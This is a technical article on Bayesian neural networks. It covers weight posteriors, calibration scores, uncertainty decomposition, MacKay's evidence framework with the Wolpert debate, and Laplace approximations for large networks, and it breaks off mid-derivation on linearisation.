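# Bayesian neural networks, from the evidence framework to Bayesian deep learning

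## What a Bayesian neural network is and how its predictions are scored

A Bayesian neural network is a neural network with a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Ordinary training produces a single value for each weight. A Bayesian neural network instead predicts by averaging the outputs from every setting of the weights that is plausible given the training data, with more plausible settings counting more. David MacKay and Radford Neal developed the approach in the early 1990s. Interest revived in the 2010s, when networks were far larger.

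The practical appeal of Bayesian neural networks is that they can show when a prediction is uncertain. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, warn that a model with 95% confidence in a wrong class gives false assurance, while a model that reports high uncertainty lets a person step in before anyone acts. Probability theory specifies how to average predictions over the network's possible weights, but nobody can compute that average exactly for a network of useful size, so most of the field consists of approximations. The open questions are how accurate these approximations are and whether the resulting probabilities are good enough to act on.

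### A small network and its training

Neal (2004), in *Bayesian Methods for Machine Learning*, a conference tutorial, writes out a network with one layer of hidden units between input and output. With a single output it is:

$$h_j(x) = \tanh\Big(a_j + \sum_i u_{ij}x_i\Big), \qquad f(x,w) = b + \sum_j v_j h_j(x)$$

Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs and squashes it to a value between −1 and 1, and the output is a weighted sum of the hidden units. We write w for all the a, u, b and v together. A network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output has thirteen weights. Modern networks stack many such layers and have millions or billions of weights.

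Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs match the training data. Gradient descent starts from random weights, computes how the loss changes with each weight, adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats. The result is a point estimate, a single setting of the weights w.

### The loss as a probability

The usual losses look like engineering choices, but they are probabilities in disguise. Take regression, where the output is a number, and suppose that each observed y equals the network's output plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The likelihood, the probability that the network with weights w assigns to the observed training outputs D, then satisfies

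$$-\log p(D \mid w) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i \big(y_i - f(x_i,w)\big)^2 + \text{constant}$$

With σ fixed, minimising squared error is equivalent to maximising the likelihood. When σ is unknown, Neal proposed in 1992 to give it a vague prior and integrate it out. For classification, the network has one output per class, and the softmax function turns these outputs into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. The negative log-likelihood is then the sum of −log p(correct class) over the training examples, which is the cross-entropy loss. An example adds 0.22 to the loss if the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.8, and 4.61 if it gives it 0.01.

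Weight decay, which adds a penalty λ‖w‖² to the loss to keep the weights small, fits the same scheme. The penalty corresponds to a prior, a distribution assigned to the weights before seeing any data. If each weight has an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero and standard deviation s, the negative logarithm of the joint prior is ‖w‖²/2s² plus a constant. Adding this to the regression loss and multiplying through by 2σ² gives squared error plus weight decay with λ = σ²/s², so a stronger penalty corresponds to a narrower prior.

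Anyone who trains with weight decay has implicitly chosen a likelihood and a prior, and keeps only the peak of the resulting posterior, called the MAP estimate. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) sets out these correspondences and adds that a MAP estimate is not Bayesian as such, because it involves no averaging. It also notes that there is no theoretical reason to prefer the Gaussian prior over others. The Gaussian became the default because it is mathematically convenient.

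### Posterior, model average and evidence

Bayes' rule combines the two ingredients into the posterior, the distribution over weights after conditioning on the training data:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}$$

For a new input x*, the Bayesian model average weights each network's prediction by its posterior probability:

$$p(y^* \mid x^*, D) = \int p(y^* \mid x^*, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw$$

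The denominator in Bayes' rule is the evidence, or marginal likelihood, the probability of the training data with the weights averaged out over the prior:

$$p(D) = \int p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\,dw$$

The evidence does not depend on w, so it does not affect how weight settings rank within one model. MacKay used it to compare models.

Neal gives a toy example small enough to do all three by brute force. Seven points lie in a plane, each in one of two classes, and under the model, some straight line separates the classes perfectly. The prior spreads lines over all orientations and over distances up to 3 from the origin. Of 10,000 lines drawn at random from this prior, 450 classify all seven points correctly, and those 450 are a sample from the posterior. The predicted probability that a new point belongs to the positive class is the share of the 450 lines that put it there. This share is near 1 on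 one side, near 0 on the other, and in between where the lines disagree. The evidence is about 450/10,000, or 0.045. Neal cautions that this value is only as meaningful as the prior, since a prior that allowed lines out to distance 10 would give smaller evidence even though the data and the lines that fit them would be the same.

### Why nobody can do the integrals

Even with only seven points, 95.5% of the draws were wasted, and Neal says the technique will not work for realistic problems. A grid is also impractical, because trying ten values for each weight requires evaluating 10¹³ networks for thirteen weights and 10 to the power of a million for a million weights. The integrals have no closed form either, since w sits inside nested nonlinear functions.

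The posterior is also spread over many different solutions. Swapping two hidden units, along with the weights into and out of them, does not change the network's output. Neither does reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a hidden unit, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). The three-unit network therefore has 3! × 2³ = 48 copies of every solution, and a network with 100 hidden units has more than 10¹⁸⁸. These copies all make the same predictions, so one could stand for the rest. But they rule out averaging the weights themselves, because the mean of a hidden unit and its sign-reversed copy has every weight at zero. Many other solutions are not copies but fit the training data about equally well. This is a worse problem, and Arbel and colleagues list it as a main obstacle to inference in deep networks. These solutions can make different predictions on new inputs, and a method that explores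 only one of them misses those differences.

The evidence is the harder of the two integrals to compute. Averaging predictions over a sample from the posterior gives an estimate of the model average, and sampling methods can draw that sample without computing the evidence, which is the denominator in Bayes' rule.

Several groups had developed parts of this approach before 1992. In 1989, Tishby, Levin and Solla treated the likelihood of a weight setting as an exponential function of its loss, and *A Statistical Approach to Learning and Generalization in Layered Neural Networks* (1990) used this to derive a Gibbs distribution over all networks of one architecture (physicists use such distributions for systems at a given temperature). In *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions*, Denker and LeCun put a Gaussian around the trained weights, with its width set by the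 second derivatives of the loss, and used it to compute error bars on the outputs of a digit reader. In *Bayesian Back-Propagation* (1991), Buntine and Weigend interpreted the penalty term as a prior and offered approximate methods for computing error bars and comparing network structures.

### Scoring the predictions

Every practical method replaces the posterior with something else, so its users need a test that does not assume the replacement is good. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) point out in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* that predictions can be tested this way, because we can check whether a new observation falls in the predicted range, whereas we never observe the true parameters. Passing such a test is evidence that the predictions are good, but much weaker evidence that the distribution over weights resembles the posterior.

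Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all the cases given a probability of 0.8, about 80% should come true. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the predictions into groups by confidence (the probability of the predicted class), takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

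$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Here are ten predictions on a two-class problem, in three groups.

| Confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.08 |

The ECE is 0.14. Merging the lower two groups reduces it to 0.12, even though the predictions are the same. Putting all ten predictions in one group reduces it to 0.02, because average confidence is 0.78 and eight of the ten are correct. Gillis and Trappenberg warn of this sensitivity to the grouping, and small groups make it worse. Over half of the 0.14 comes from two correct answers at confidence 0.6, which a perfectly calibrated network would produce 36% of the time by chance.

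A network can also have low ECE without making useful predictions. If two classes are equally common, a network that outputs 0.5 for every input is calibrated but does not distinguish between them.

Two other scores don't require grouping the predictions. The log-likelihood on test data is the average of log p(observed outcome), and higher is better. The Brier score, for two classes, is the average of (p − y)², where p is the probability given to one class and y is 1 if that class occurs and 0 if not. With more classes, the squared differences are summed over the classes. A lower Brier score is better. Both are proper scoring rules, which means that on average a forecaster scores best by stating the true probability. The ten predictions have a log-likelihood of −0.57 and a Brier score of 0.18, against −0.69 and 0.25 for the network that always outputs 0.5, so both scores rank the more informative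 predictions higher. Log-likelihood penalizes confident errors more heavily. A single probability of zero on an outcome that occurs makes it minus infinity, whereas the two-class Brier score penalizes any one prediction by at most 1.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A predicted probability of 0.5 can mean that the outcome is equally likely either way or that the network was trained on too little data to predict it, and none of these scores distinguishes the two cases. Aleatoric uncertainty, such as that from noisy labels, would remain even if the right network were known. Epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data could remove, and it appears as differences between the predictions of plausible networks.

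The standard way to separate them uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is: H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits, which for two classes runs from 0 (certainty) to 1 (an even split). Take M networks from the posterior with predictions p₁ to p_M and average p̄. Then:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

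*Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that fixing one network removes the epistemic part, so the remaining entropy is aleatoric. Since nobody knows which network to fix, one averages this entropy over the posterior. The epistemic term is the mutual information between the outcome and the weights, which is how much one would expect to learn about the outcome by learning the right weights. For a single trained network, it is zero on every input because there are no other network's predictions to differ from.

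Suppose one network gives the first of two classes a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.01. The average is 0.5, so total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each network's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so the aleatoric part is 0.08 bits and the epistemic part is 0.92. Now suppose both networks give 0.5 for a second input. The average and total uncertainty are the same, but all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. Anyone choosing which example to label next should choose the first input, where the networks disagree, but total entropy cannot distinguish it from the second.

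For regression, Haußmann and colleagues similarly split total variance into the average of the networks' noise variances (aleatoric) and the variance of their mean predictions (epistemic).

### Objections to the split

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the algebra but dispute its interpretation. In their sharpest example, one learner considers every probability between 0 and 1 equally likely for a class, which is the textbook representation of complete ignorance. Another is sure that the class either always occurs or never does, and considers the two equally likely. Total uncertainty is 1 bit for both, because it depends only on the average probability. Epistemic uncertainty is about 0.28 bits for the first learner and 1 bit for the second, even though the second knows a good deal more.

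That result is odd only if the epistemic term is meant to measure ignorance. The term correctly measures how much learning the right network would reveal about the outcome, since that knowledge would take the second learner from even odds to certainty. This defence works when the term is used to choose what to label, but it is less convincing when a doctor takes a low epistemic value to mean that the model has learned enough about the case.

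Their complaint about the aleatoric term is harder to answer. The term is an average over the learner's current beliefs, so where those beliefs are poor, the estimate is off by an unknown amount and is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true noise. The average is also coarse, because it is usually practical to train only five to ten networks.

Later work has mostly looked for replacements. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) builds on the criticism by proposing measures computed label by label. Schweighofer and colleagues, whose 2023 proposal Gillis and Trappenberg review, compare networks pair by pair using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution lies from another), partly because mutual information stays low when networks differ but are all unsure. Two networks at 0.7 and 0.3 favour opposite classes, yet their mutual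 information is only 0.12 bits. The pairwise measure gives 0.24 bits, but it has no upper limit. It is 3.2 bits for 0.99 and 0.01 and 6.6 bits for 0.9999 and 0.0001, so one near-zero probability can outweigh everything else. Gillis and Trappenberg leave the choice of measure to tests on the task at hand.

Whichever formula is used, the split between irreducible and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model. Haußmann and colleagues give the example of a die roll, which is pure chance for a model given only the faces but predictable in principle for one that tracks the throw. Outside quantum physics, "irreducible" mostly means irreducible with these inputs and this kind of network. The model also limits what the epistemic term can reveal. If no setting of the weights can represent the truth, more data will still concentrate the posterior and shrink the disagreement that the term measures towards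 zero, but the error will remain.

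## MacKay's evidence framework

The posterior and the model average both depend on the noise level and the width of the prior, neither of which is known in advance. The usual way to set them is to hold back part of the data and test several strengths of weight decay on it. That leaves less data for training, and with more than two or three constants there are too many combinations to try. In three papers of 1992, David MacKay showed how to set the constants from the training data alone, by choosing the values with the highest evidence. The first, *Bayesian Interpolation*, credits the method to Gull and Skilling, who had used it to reconstruct images, and demonstrates it by fitting curves to noisy points. The second, *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, applies it to neural networks, and the third extends it to classifiers.

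### From the loss to a Gaussian

MacKay writes the training objective as

$$M(w) = \beta E_D + \alpha E_W, \qquad E_D = \tfrac12\sum_n \big(y_n - f(x_n,w)\big)^2, \qquad E_W = \tfrac12\sum_i w_i^2$$

Here β = 1/σ² is the inverse of the noise variance, and α = 1/s² is the inverse of the prior variance. Their ratio α/β is the weight decay constant, but the error bars depend on the separate values, because these determine how steeply M rises away from its minimum.

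The weights that minimise M are the MAP estimate, w_MP. MacKay then computes A, the matrix of second derivatives of M at w_MP, and uses a Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a Gaussian with mean w_MP and covariance A⁻¹. The Gaussian is narrow in directions where M curves sharply, because a small step there raises M a lot, and wide in directions where M is flat. When the output is linear in the weights, as it is for a polynomial, M is quadratic and the Gaussian is exact. For a neural network, the Gaussian describes the posterior near one solution and ignores the others.

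Error bars follow directly. If g is the gradient of the output at x with respect to the weights, the variance of a new observation there is approximately

$$g^\top A^{-1} g + \frac{1}{\beta}$$

The first term is epistemic and grows where data are sparse, and the second is aleatoric. Both assume that the model is right. In one of MacKay's curve-fitting examples, the data contain a sharp jump, but the error bars do not widen there. The model gives sharp jumps almost no probability, so it attributes the stray point to an improbable draw of noise.

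### The evidence and the Occam factor

Once the posterior is a Gaussian, the integral for the evidence has a closed form. With k weights and N observed output values, and with E_D and E_W taken at w_MP, it is

$$\log p(D \mid \alpha,\beta) = -\beta E_D - \alpha E_W - \tfrac12\log\det A + \tfrac{k}{2}\log\alpha + \tfrac{N}{2}\log\beta - \tfrac{N}{2}\log 2\pi$$

The terms in E_D and N are the log-likelihood of the best fit. The remaining three are the logarithm of what Gull called the Occam factor, after Occam's razor, the principle that one should not prefer a needlessly complex model. To see what it measures, rotate the weights so that the second derivatives of βE_D form a diagonal matrix with entries λ₁ to λ_k. Each λ_i measures how strongly the data determine the weight in direction i. The diagonal entries of A are then λ_i + α, and

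$$\text{Occam factor} = e^{-\alpha E_W}\prod_i \sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{\lambda_i+\alpha}}$$

The prior has width 1/√α in every direction and the posterior has width 1/√(λ_i + α), so each square root in the determinant term is the ratio of the posterior width to the prior width. Each weight that the data determine much more tightly than the prior did lowers the evidence, because a flexible model spreads its probability over many possible data sets and can give only a little to the one that occurred. Lowering α improves the fit term by letting the curve follow the data more closely, but it also reduces the determinant term by widening the prior and shrinking the ratios.

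The penalty depends on the range of shapes a model can fit, not simply on its number of weights. MacKay fitted 37 noisy points with polynomials of increasing degree, and the evidence rose steeply, peaked and then declined slowly as further terms let the polynomial fit more shapes. When he fitted the same points with a sum of evenly spaced bumps, the evidence stayed roughly level however many bumps he added, because packing bumps of a fixed width more densely does not produce new shapes. On a second data set, which he had generated from a three-coefficient Hermite function (a polynomial times a bell curve), the log evidence was 42.2 for the Hermite model and 27.1 for its best rival, which made the true model more than a million times as probable.

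Small neural networks did respectably in the same comparison, with 25 weights on the first data set and 19 on the second. Relabelling a network's hidden units and flipping their signs gives identical copies of a solution, and the Gaussian covers only one of them. MacKay notes that the evidence should therefore be multiplied by the number of copies. With eight hidden units, that number is 8! × 2⁸, or about ten million, which adds 16 to the log evidence. Omitting this correction could reverse the ranking of a network and a polynomial.

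### How many weights the data determine

One could search for the best α and β by evaluating the log evidence over a grid, but the maximum satisfies two simple equations. Differentiate with respect to α. The effect of α on w_MP drops out, because M is already at its minimum there, and log det A is the sum of log(λ_i + α). At the maximum,

$$-E_W - \frac12\sum_i\frac{1}{\lambda_i+\alpha} + \frac{k}{2\alpha} = 0$$

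Multiplying by 2α and rearranging gives

$$2\alpha E_W = k - \sum_i \frac{\alpha}{\lambda_i+\alpha} = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\alpha} = \gamma$$

MacKay calls γ the number of good parameter measurements, and it is now usually known as the effective number of parameters. A weight that the data determine well (λ_i much larger than α) adds nearly 1 to the sum, and a weight that only the prior holds in place adds nearly 0. Differentiating with respect to β, to which every λ_i is proportional, gives 2βE_D = N − γ. The two conditions become update rules:

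$$\alpha \leftarrow \frac{\gamma}{2E_W}, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \frac{N-\gamma}{2E_D}$$

Training alternates between adjusting the weights and applying these rules. The first sets the prior variance to the sum of squared weights divided by γ, the effective number of weights determined by the data. The second estimates the noise variance by dividing the sum of squared residuals by N − γ, because the fit has absorbed about γ units of noise. This generalises the usual correction to the sample variance, which divides by N − 1 because the mean was fitted to the same data. In a network, the λ_i also change with the weights, but the derivation ignores this.

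For two weights with λ = (100, 0.1) and α = 1, the first contributes 100/101 = 0.990 to γ and the second 0.1/1.1 = 0.091, so γ is about 1.08 out of a possible 2. Each fitted weight equals λ_i/(λ_i + α) times its maximum-likelihood value, so the first is 99% of that value and the second is 9%. The Occam factor includes the ratio of posterior width to prior width, which is about 0.1 for the first weight and 0.95 for the second, so the second incurs almost no penalty. If the maximum-likelihood weights are 3 and 2, which are large for a prior with variance 1, the first update lowers α from 1 to 0.12. After a few more rounds, α settles at 0.146 and γ at 1.41. γ is higher than before because the data determine more of the second weight under a looser prior.

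The evidence framework requires the matrix A, which has k² entries for a network with k weights. MacKay computed it explicitly for networks of a few hundred weights. For a million weights it would have 10¹² entries, and later versions of the method for large networks all approximate it.

### The robot arm

Choosing α by maximising the evidence is only useful if high evidence goes with good predictions. MacKay tested this in the second 1992 paper on a simulated robot arm with two joints. The network had to predict the hand's two coordinates from the two joint angles, using 200 training examples with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05 on each coordinate. He trained networks with different numbers of hidden units from different starting weights, and plotted the log evidence of each solution against its error on test data. With a single α for all the weights, higher evidence correlated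 poorly with lower test error.

He then divided the weights into three groups, each with its own α: the weights from inputs to hidden units, the biases of the hidden units, and the weights and biases of the outputs. With this change, the correlation became good. MacKay concluded that the original prior had been wrong and that the mismatch had revealed this. *Bayesian Interpolation* describes a precedent from image reconstruction. People who tuned α to get good pictures had never noticed the problem with their prior. Choosing α by the evidence gave disappointing pictures, which led researchers to look for and find better priors.

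In *On the Use of Evidence in Neural Networks*, Wolpert objected that MacKay had changed his model while looking at the test set, so the improved correlation on that set proved little. He argued that MacKay should have used a separate validation set, but added that anyone willing to trust a validation set could use it to choose α and β directly, without the evidence. He also mocked the idea that a poor Bayesian result is never wrong, only an opportunity to learn.

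MacKay's diagnosis of this particular failure is sound, and we can check it without test data. Suppose we measure the joint angles in degrees instead of radians. The inputs become 57 times larger, so the first-layer weights must be 57 times smaller to compute the same function, while the output weights stay the same. A prior with one α for both layers therefore makes different assumptions about the function depending on the units. This dependence is undesirable, and using separate constants removes it.

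This experiment gives much weaker support to the wider claim that the evidence predicts test error once the prior is sound. Wolpert is right that the repaired model needed a fresh test set. Any failure can also be blamed on a bad prior afterwards, so that explanation should count only when there is an independent reason to believe it, as there was here.

Even with a good prior, the evidence and test error need not agree, partly because test error is noisy. In the curve-fitting problem, the evidence gave a range for α of 1.3 to 5.0, but the best α differed by more than that range between two test sets, each more than twice the size of the training set. MacKay also points out that test error measures only the single best-fitting curve, whereas the evidence takes into account all the curves around it. Two models can therefore have the same best-fitting curve but different evidence if one is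 more flexible. Wolpert argued from the same curve-fitting results that almost any method of choosing α would have passed the test, because test error hardly changed as α varied over three orders of magnitude. Modern work on large networks has given more reasons to doubt the evidence as a guide to test performance.

### Automatic relevance determination

A model can use more than three values of α. With a validation set, each extra constant multiplies the number of combinations to try. But the evidence has a gradient with respect to every constant, so one can adjust them all together during training. Automatic relevance determination (ARD), which MacKay developed with Neal, uses this to determine which inputs matter. It gives every input its own α, which controls the weights from that input to the hidden units.

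In a finite data set, even a useless input correlates slightly with the output by chance, and ordinary weight decay leaves it with small nonzero weights that add noise to the predictions. Under ARD, the update rule applies to each group c separately, α_c = γ_c/(2E_W(c)). If the data support only tiny weights from an input, E_W(c) is small, α_c rises, the weights shrink further, and the input is effectively switched off. MacKay cautioned in *Bayesian Non-Linear Modeling for the Prediction Competition* that maximising over many constants at once can lead to an unrepresentative peak, but he expected to avoid this because the relevance of one input should be roughly independent of that of another.

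The American Society of Heating, Refrigeration and Air Conditioning Engineers ran the competition from December 1992 to April 1993. In Part A, entrants received hourly readings of temperature, humidity, sunlight and wind at a building from September to December 1989, along with its consumption of electricity, cooling water and heating water. With 2,926 data points for each of these three targets, they had to predict consumption over the next 1,282 hours from the weather alone. In Part B, they had to predict the output of an expensive sun-tracking light sensor from the readings of four cheap fixed ones.

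MacKay did not know how much weather history would be useful, so he included moving averages over several time scales, along with many encodings of the date and hour, and relied on ARD to determine which inputs were relevant. Each network for part A had between four and eight hidden units and 28 constants to optimise, and took about a day to train on a Sun workstation. He trained about twenty networks for each target, averaged the predictions of the best, and won. The scores below are root mean square errors as a percentage of the mean, so lower is better.

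| Target | MacKay's entry | Same networks, ARD off | Runner-up | Median entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 10.3 | 11.4 | 11.8 | 16.9 |
| Cooling water | 13.0 | 13.5 | 13.0 | 14.8 |
| Heating water | 15.2 | 14.2 | 30.6 | 31.0 |
| Sun-tracking sensor | 3.20 | not tested | 2.75 | 6.19 |

For the third column, MacKay trained the finished networks further with only the three standard constants. This raised the error on validation data by 5% to 30%. On the competition's test data the difference was smaller, and the networks without ARD did better on heating water, which accounts for about nine tenths of his lead over the runner-up in part A. The relation between heating and temperature shifted in the test period. MacKay's networks predicted the shift, while most entrants' predictions were badly biased. So the 28 constants in the final fit did not win the competition. MacKay suggests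 that ARD may have helped most by guiding his choice of inputs, in particular by leading him to include long time delays. In part B, ARD discarded the time delays and the day of the week, which are irrelevant to a light sensor, before he had worked out what the data were.

The win is weaker evidence for the rest of the framework. MacKay lists not needing a validation set as an advantage of the Bayesian approach, but he trained on only a quarter of the part A data, partly for speed, and used the rest for validation. He had run into numerical problems when computing the evidence for whole networks, so he ranked them by validation error. The competition therefore tested the updates for α but not the use of evidence to compare models. The organisers also did not ask for error bars, so the result is not evidence about calibration. Good error bars would have been hard to produce anyway, because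 students stayed away for the first weeks of January and the computer science department moved out of the building, and neither could have been predicted from the training data.

### Moderated outputs for classifiers

A classifier has no noise level to estimate, so the cross-entropy loss replaces βE_D in the objective and the rest of the procedure stays the same. A classifier's output is already a probability, and averaging over the weights changes that probability, whereas in regression the weight uncertainty widens the error bars and leaves the prediction unchanged.

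Consider two classes. The network computes a number a, the activation, and the logistic function turns it into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ). The Gaussian over the weights makes a approximately Gaussian too, with mean a_MP and variance v = gᵀA⁻¹g. Averaging the logistic function over this Gaussian has no closed form, but in the third 1992 paper, *The Evidence Framework Applied to Classification Networks*, MacKay uses a close approximation:

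$$p(\text{class 1} \mid x, D) \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa a_{MP}}}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}$$

MacKay calls the result a moderated output because κ, which is at most 1, pulls the probability towards 0.5. For example, when a_MP = 4, the trained network alone gives 0.98 regardless of v. The moderated probability is 0.97 if the input resembles the training data and v is 1, but 0.81 if the input is unlike the training data and v is 16.

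Moderation never moves a probability across 0.5, so it changes neither the predicted class nor the accuracy. It helps when one kind of error is worse than the other. Someone who acts only when the probability is above 0.9 would act on the first input but not the second.

### Optimise the constants, or integrate them out?

So far α and β have been treated as known once the updates settle. Probability theory prescribes something else, which is to average over every value they might have. Buntine and Weigend had done this in 1991. Titterington, in *Bayesian Methods For Neural Networks And Related Models*, notes that they integrated α out of the posterior. With a prior that is flat over log α, the integral is easy, and the prior over the weights becomes

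$$p(w) \propto \Big(\sum_i w_i^2\Big)^{-k/2}$$

One can then find the peak of the resulting posterior and fit a Gaussian there. Wolpert argued that this was better in every respect, because the formula is exact and holds for every data set, whereas MacKay's α has to be recomputed for each one. If the noise level is known and the prior over α is flat, the exact posterior peaks at w = 0 whatever the data are. The evidence procedure puts the peak somewhere else, so Wolpert counted its whole answer as approximation error. He agreed that w = 0 is a silly answer and blamed it on MacKay's choice of prior, but said that a more reasonable prior with a high upper limit on α would change little.

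MacKay, in *Hyperparameters*, replied that the peak is the wrong thing to look at. The two procedures turn out to be nearly the same algorithm. Both minimise M for some α and then reset α from the fitted weights, and they differ in one symbol:

$$\text{evidence: } \frac{1}{\alpha} = \frac{\sum_i w_i^2}{\gamma} \qquad\qquad \text{integrate, then maximise: } \frac{1}{\alpha} = \frac{\sum_i w_i^2}{k}$$

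The second rule divides by the total number of weights, including those the data do not determine and the prior holds near zero. This makes typical weights look smaller than they are, so the rule makes the prior too narrow.

His example is a batch of widgets, each with an unknown property that we measure with noise of standard deviation 1. The four readings are 3.2, −3.2, 2.8 and −2.8. The evidence procedure estimates the true values as 2.8, −2.8, 2.5 and −2.5, each with an error bar of 0.9, and the rival method gives almost the same. Adding four unmeasured widgets to the batch should not change the estimates for the first four. Under the evidence procedure it doesn't, because unmeasured widgets add nothing to γ. In the rival method it doubles k from 4 to 8, and the estimates shrink to 0.04, −0.04, 0.035 and −0.035, with error bars of only 0.11.

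The rival method found a true peak of the exact posterior, but in many dimensions a very high peak can contain almost no probability because it occupies so little volume. For example, two Gaussians in 1,000 dimensions whose widths differ by 1% hold the same total probability, but the narrower one is about 20,000 times as dense at its centre. Integrating over α mixes Gaussians of many widths, and the narrowest of them determine where the peak is. MacKay advises integrating over as many variables as possible and maximising over the few that remain. Since there are usually far more weights than constants, this means integrating over the weights.

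Wolpert also complained that nobody had established when the evidence approximation is valid. MacKay supplied conditions for models that are linear in the weights and have Gaussian noise. The data must not be grossly at odds with the model, and γ must be large enough to determine α. The uncertainty in log α is about √(2/γ), so at γ = 3 the data determine α to within a factor of about 2.3, and predictions are often insensitive to changes of that size. Under these conditions, the errors in the mean and spread of a prediction shrink in proportion to 1/√γ. The exception is a prediction that depends on the weights along the direction of w_MP, for which the error bar is too small. MacKay gives a correction for this case. He expected the result to extend to neural networks but did not prove it.

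MacKay has the better argument about which of the two Gaussians to use, and the widget example settles the question for anyone who wants predictions. Wolpert was right, however, that somebody still has to choose the prior. A distribution over α, together with the Gaussian prior for each α, fixes one prior over the weights before any data arrive, and picking the best α afterwards approximates the use of that prior. MacKay's statement that one can try many priors and compare them in the light of the data can wrongly suggest that the data determine the prior. *Bayesian Interpolation* concedes that the correct procedure is to integrate over α and that using the single best value is an approximation. When γ is too small for this approximation, MacKay recommends keeping α as an explicit variable and integrating over it last. Sampling methods can do this without fitting a Gaussian, by drawing values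 of α along with the weights.

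## Laplace approximations for modern networks

For a network with a million weights, MacKay's matrix A has 10¹² entries, which fill 4 terabytes at four bytes each, and inverting it takes on the order of 10¹⁸ operations. For an image classifier with 28 million weights, small by current standards, A would fill 3 petabytes. But the Laplace approximation can start from an already trained network, which is a large practical advantage, so researchers kept the Gaussian and looked for substitutes for A that need less memory and computation.

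### Cheaper versions of the matrix

Nearly all of them begin with the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN). Let J(x) be the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs at x with respect to the weights, with one row per output, and let H(x) be the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. Then

$$A \approx \text{GGN} + \alpha I, \qquad \text{GGN} = \sum_n J(x_n)^\top H(x_n)\, J(x_n)$$

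The GGN approximation drops the part of A that comes from the curvature of the network itself. This part is small when the network fits the data well. The GGN also has no negative eigenvalues. The full matrix can have them if training stops short of a minimum, and they would imply negative variances, which a Gaussian cannot have. For squared error and cross-entropy, the GGN equals the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly the predicted distribution changes as the weights change.

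The GGN is as large as A, so it needs further approximation. Keeping only the diagonal reduces storage to one number per weight but treats the weights as uncorrelated. Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018), in *A Scalable Laplace Approximation for Neural Networks*, instead used Kronecker factors, which other researchers had developed to speed up training. For a single example, the block of the GGN for one layer is a Kronecker product of two small matrices (every entry of one multiplied by every entry of the other). One comes from the layer's inputs and the other from the derivatives at its outputs. The method averages each small matrix over the data and takes the Kronecker product of the averages, which only approximates the average of the products. It also ignores correlations between layers. But a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs then needs only two matrices of a million entries each,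 or 8 megabytes instead of 4 terabytes, and inverting them takes about 2 × 10⁹ operations.

A more drastic way to save memory is to treat only the last layer's weights as uncertain. With 512 features and ten classes, that layer has 5,120 weights, and its full matrix takes 105 megabytes. This approach ignores uncertainty in the features. It also needs too much memory when there are many classes. With 768 features and 1,000 classes, the full matrix takes 2.4 terabytes, so even the last layer needs Kronecker factors.

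*Laplace Redux* (2021) collected these options in a PyTorch library and argued that the method was wrongly reputed to require heavy computation and give inferior results. *laplax* (2025) is a similar package for JAX, another framework for training networks.

### Why samples from the Gaussian predict badly

The obvious way to use the Gaussian is to draw weights from it, run the network with each draw and average the predictions. Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, using a network of 44,000 weights on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Accuracy was 14.6%, compared with about 10% for guessing.

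They explain the failure with a network of two weights, f(x) = w₁·ReLU(w₂x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For positive w₂, only the product w₁w₂ matters, so doubling one weight and halving the other leaves the function unchanged. Suppose training ends at w₁ = w₂ = 1. The weights that give the same function form a curve, which runs in the direction (1, −1) at that point. The GGN is zero in that direction, so the Gaussian stays as wide as the prior there, however much data there is. But the Gaussian extends along a straight line, while the curve bends away. If the prior has standard deviation 1, a draw one standard deviation along the line is (1.71, 0.29). The product of these weights is 0.5, so the network outputs half what it should for every positive input.

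A large network has many such directions because the rank of the GGN is at most the number of training examples times the number of outputs. With a million weights, 10,000 examples and ten classes, at least 900,000 directions have no curvature from the data, and each draw moves along all of them. Consistent with this, Roy and colleagues found that the damage shrank as they added training data, which raises the rank. A narrower prior also helps, but they note that it shrinks the predictive uncertainty to almost zero.

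### Linearising the network

The standard repair is to replace the network, for prediction only, with its tangent at the trained weights ŵ:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x,w) = f(x,\hat w) + J(x)(w-\hat w)$$

In the two-weight example, moving along (1, −1) now changes nothing, because the two effects on the output cancel exactly. The output is linear in the weights, so a Gaussian over the weights with covariance Σ gives a Gaussian over the outputs, with mean f(x, ŵ) and covariance

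$$J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^\top$$

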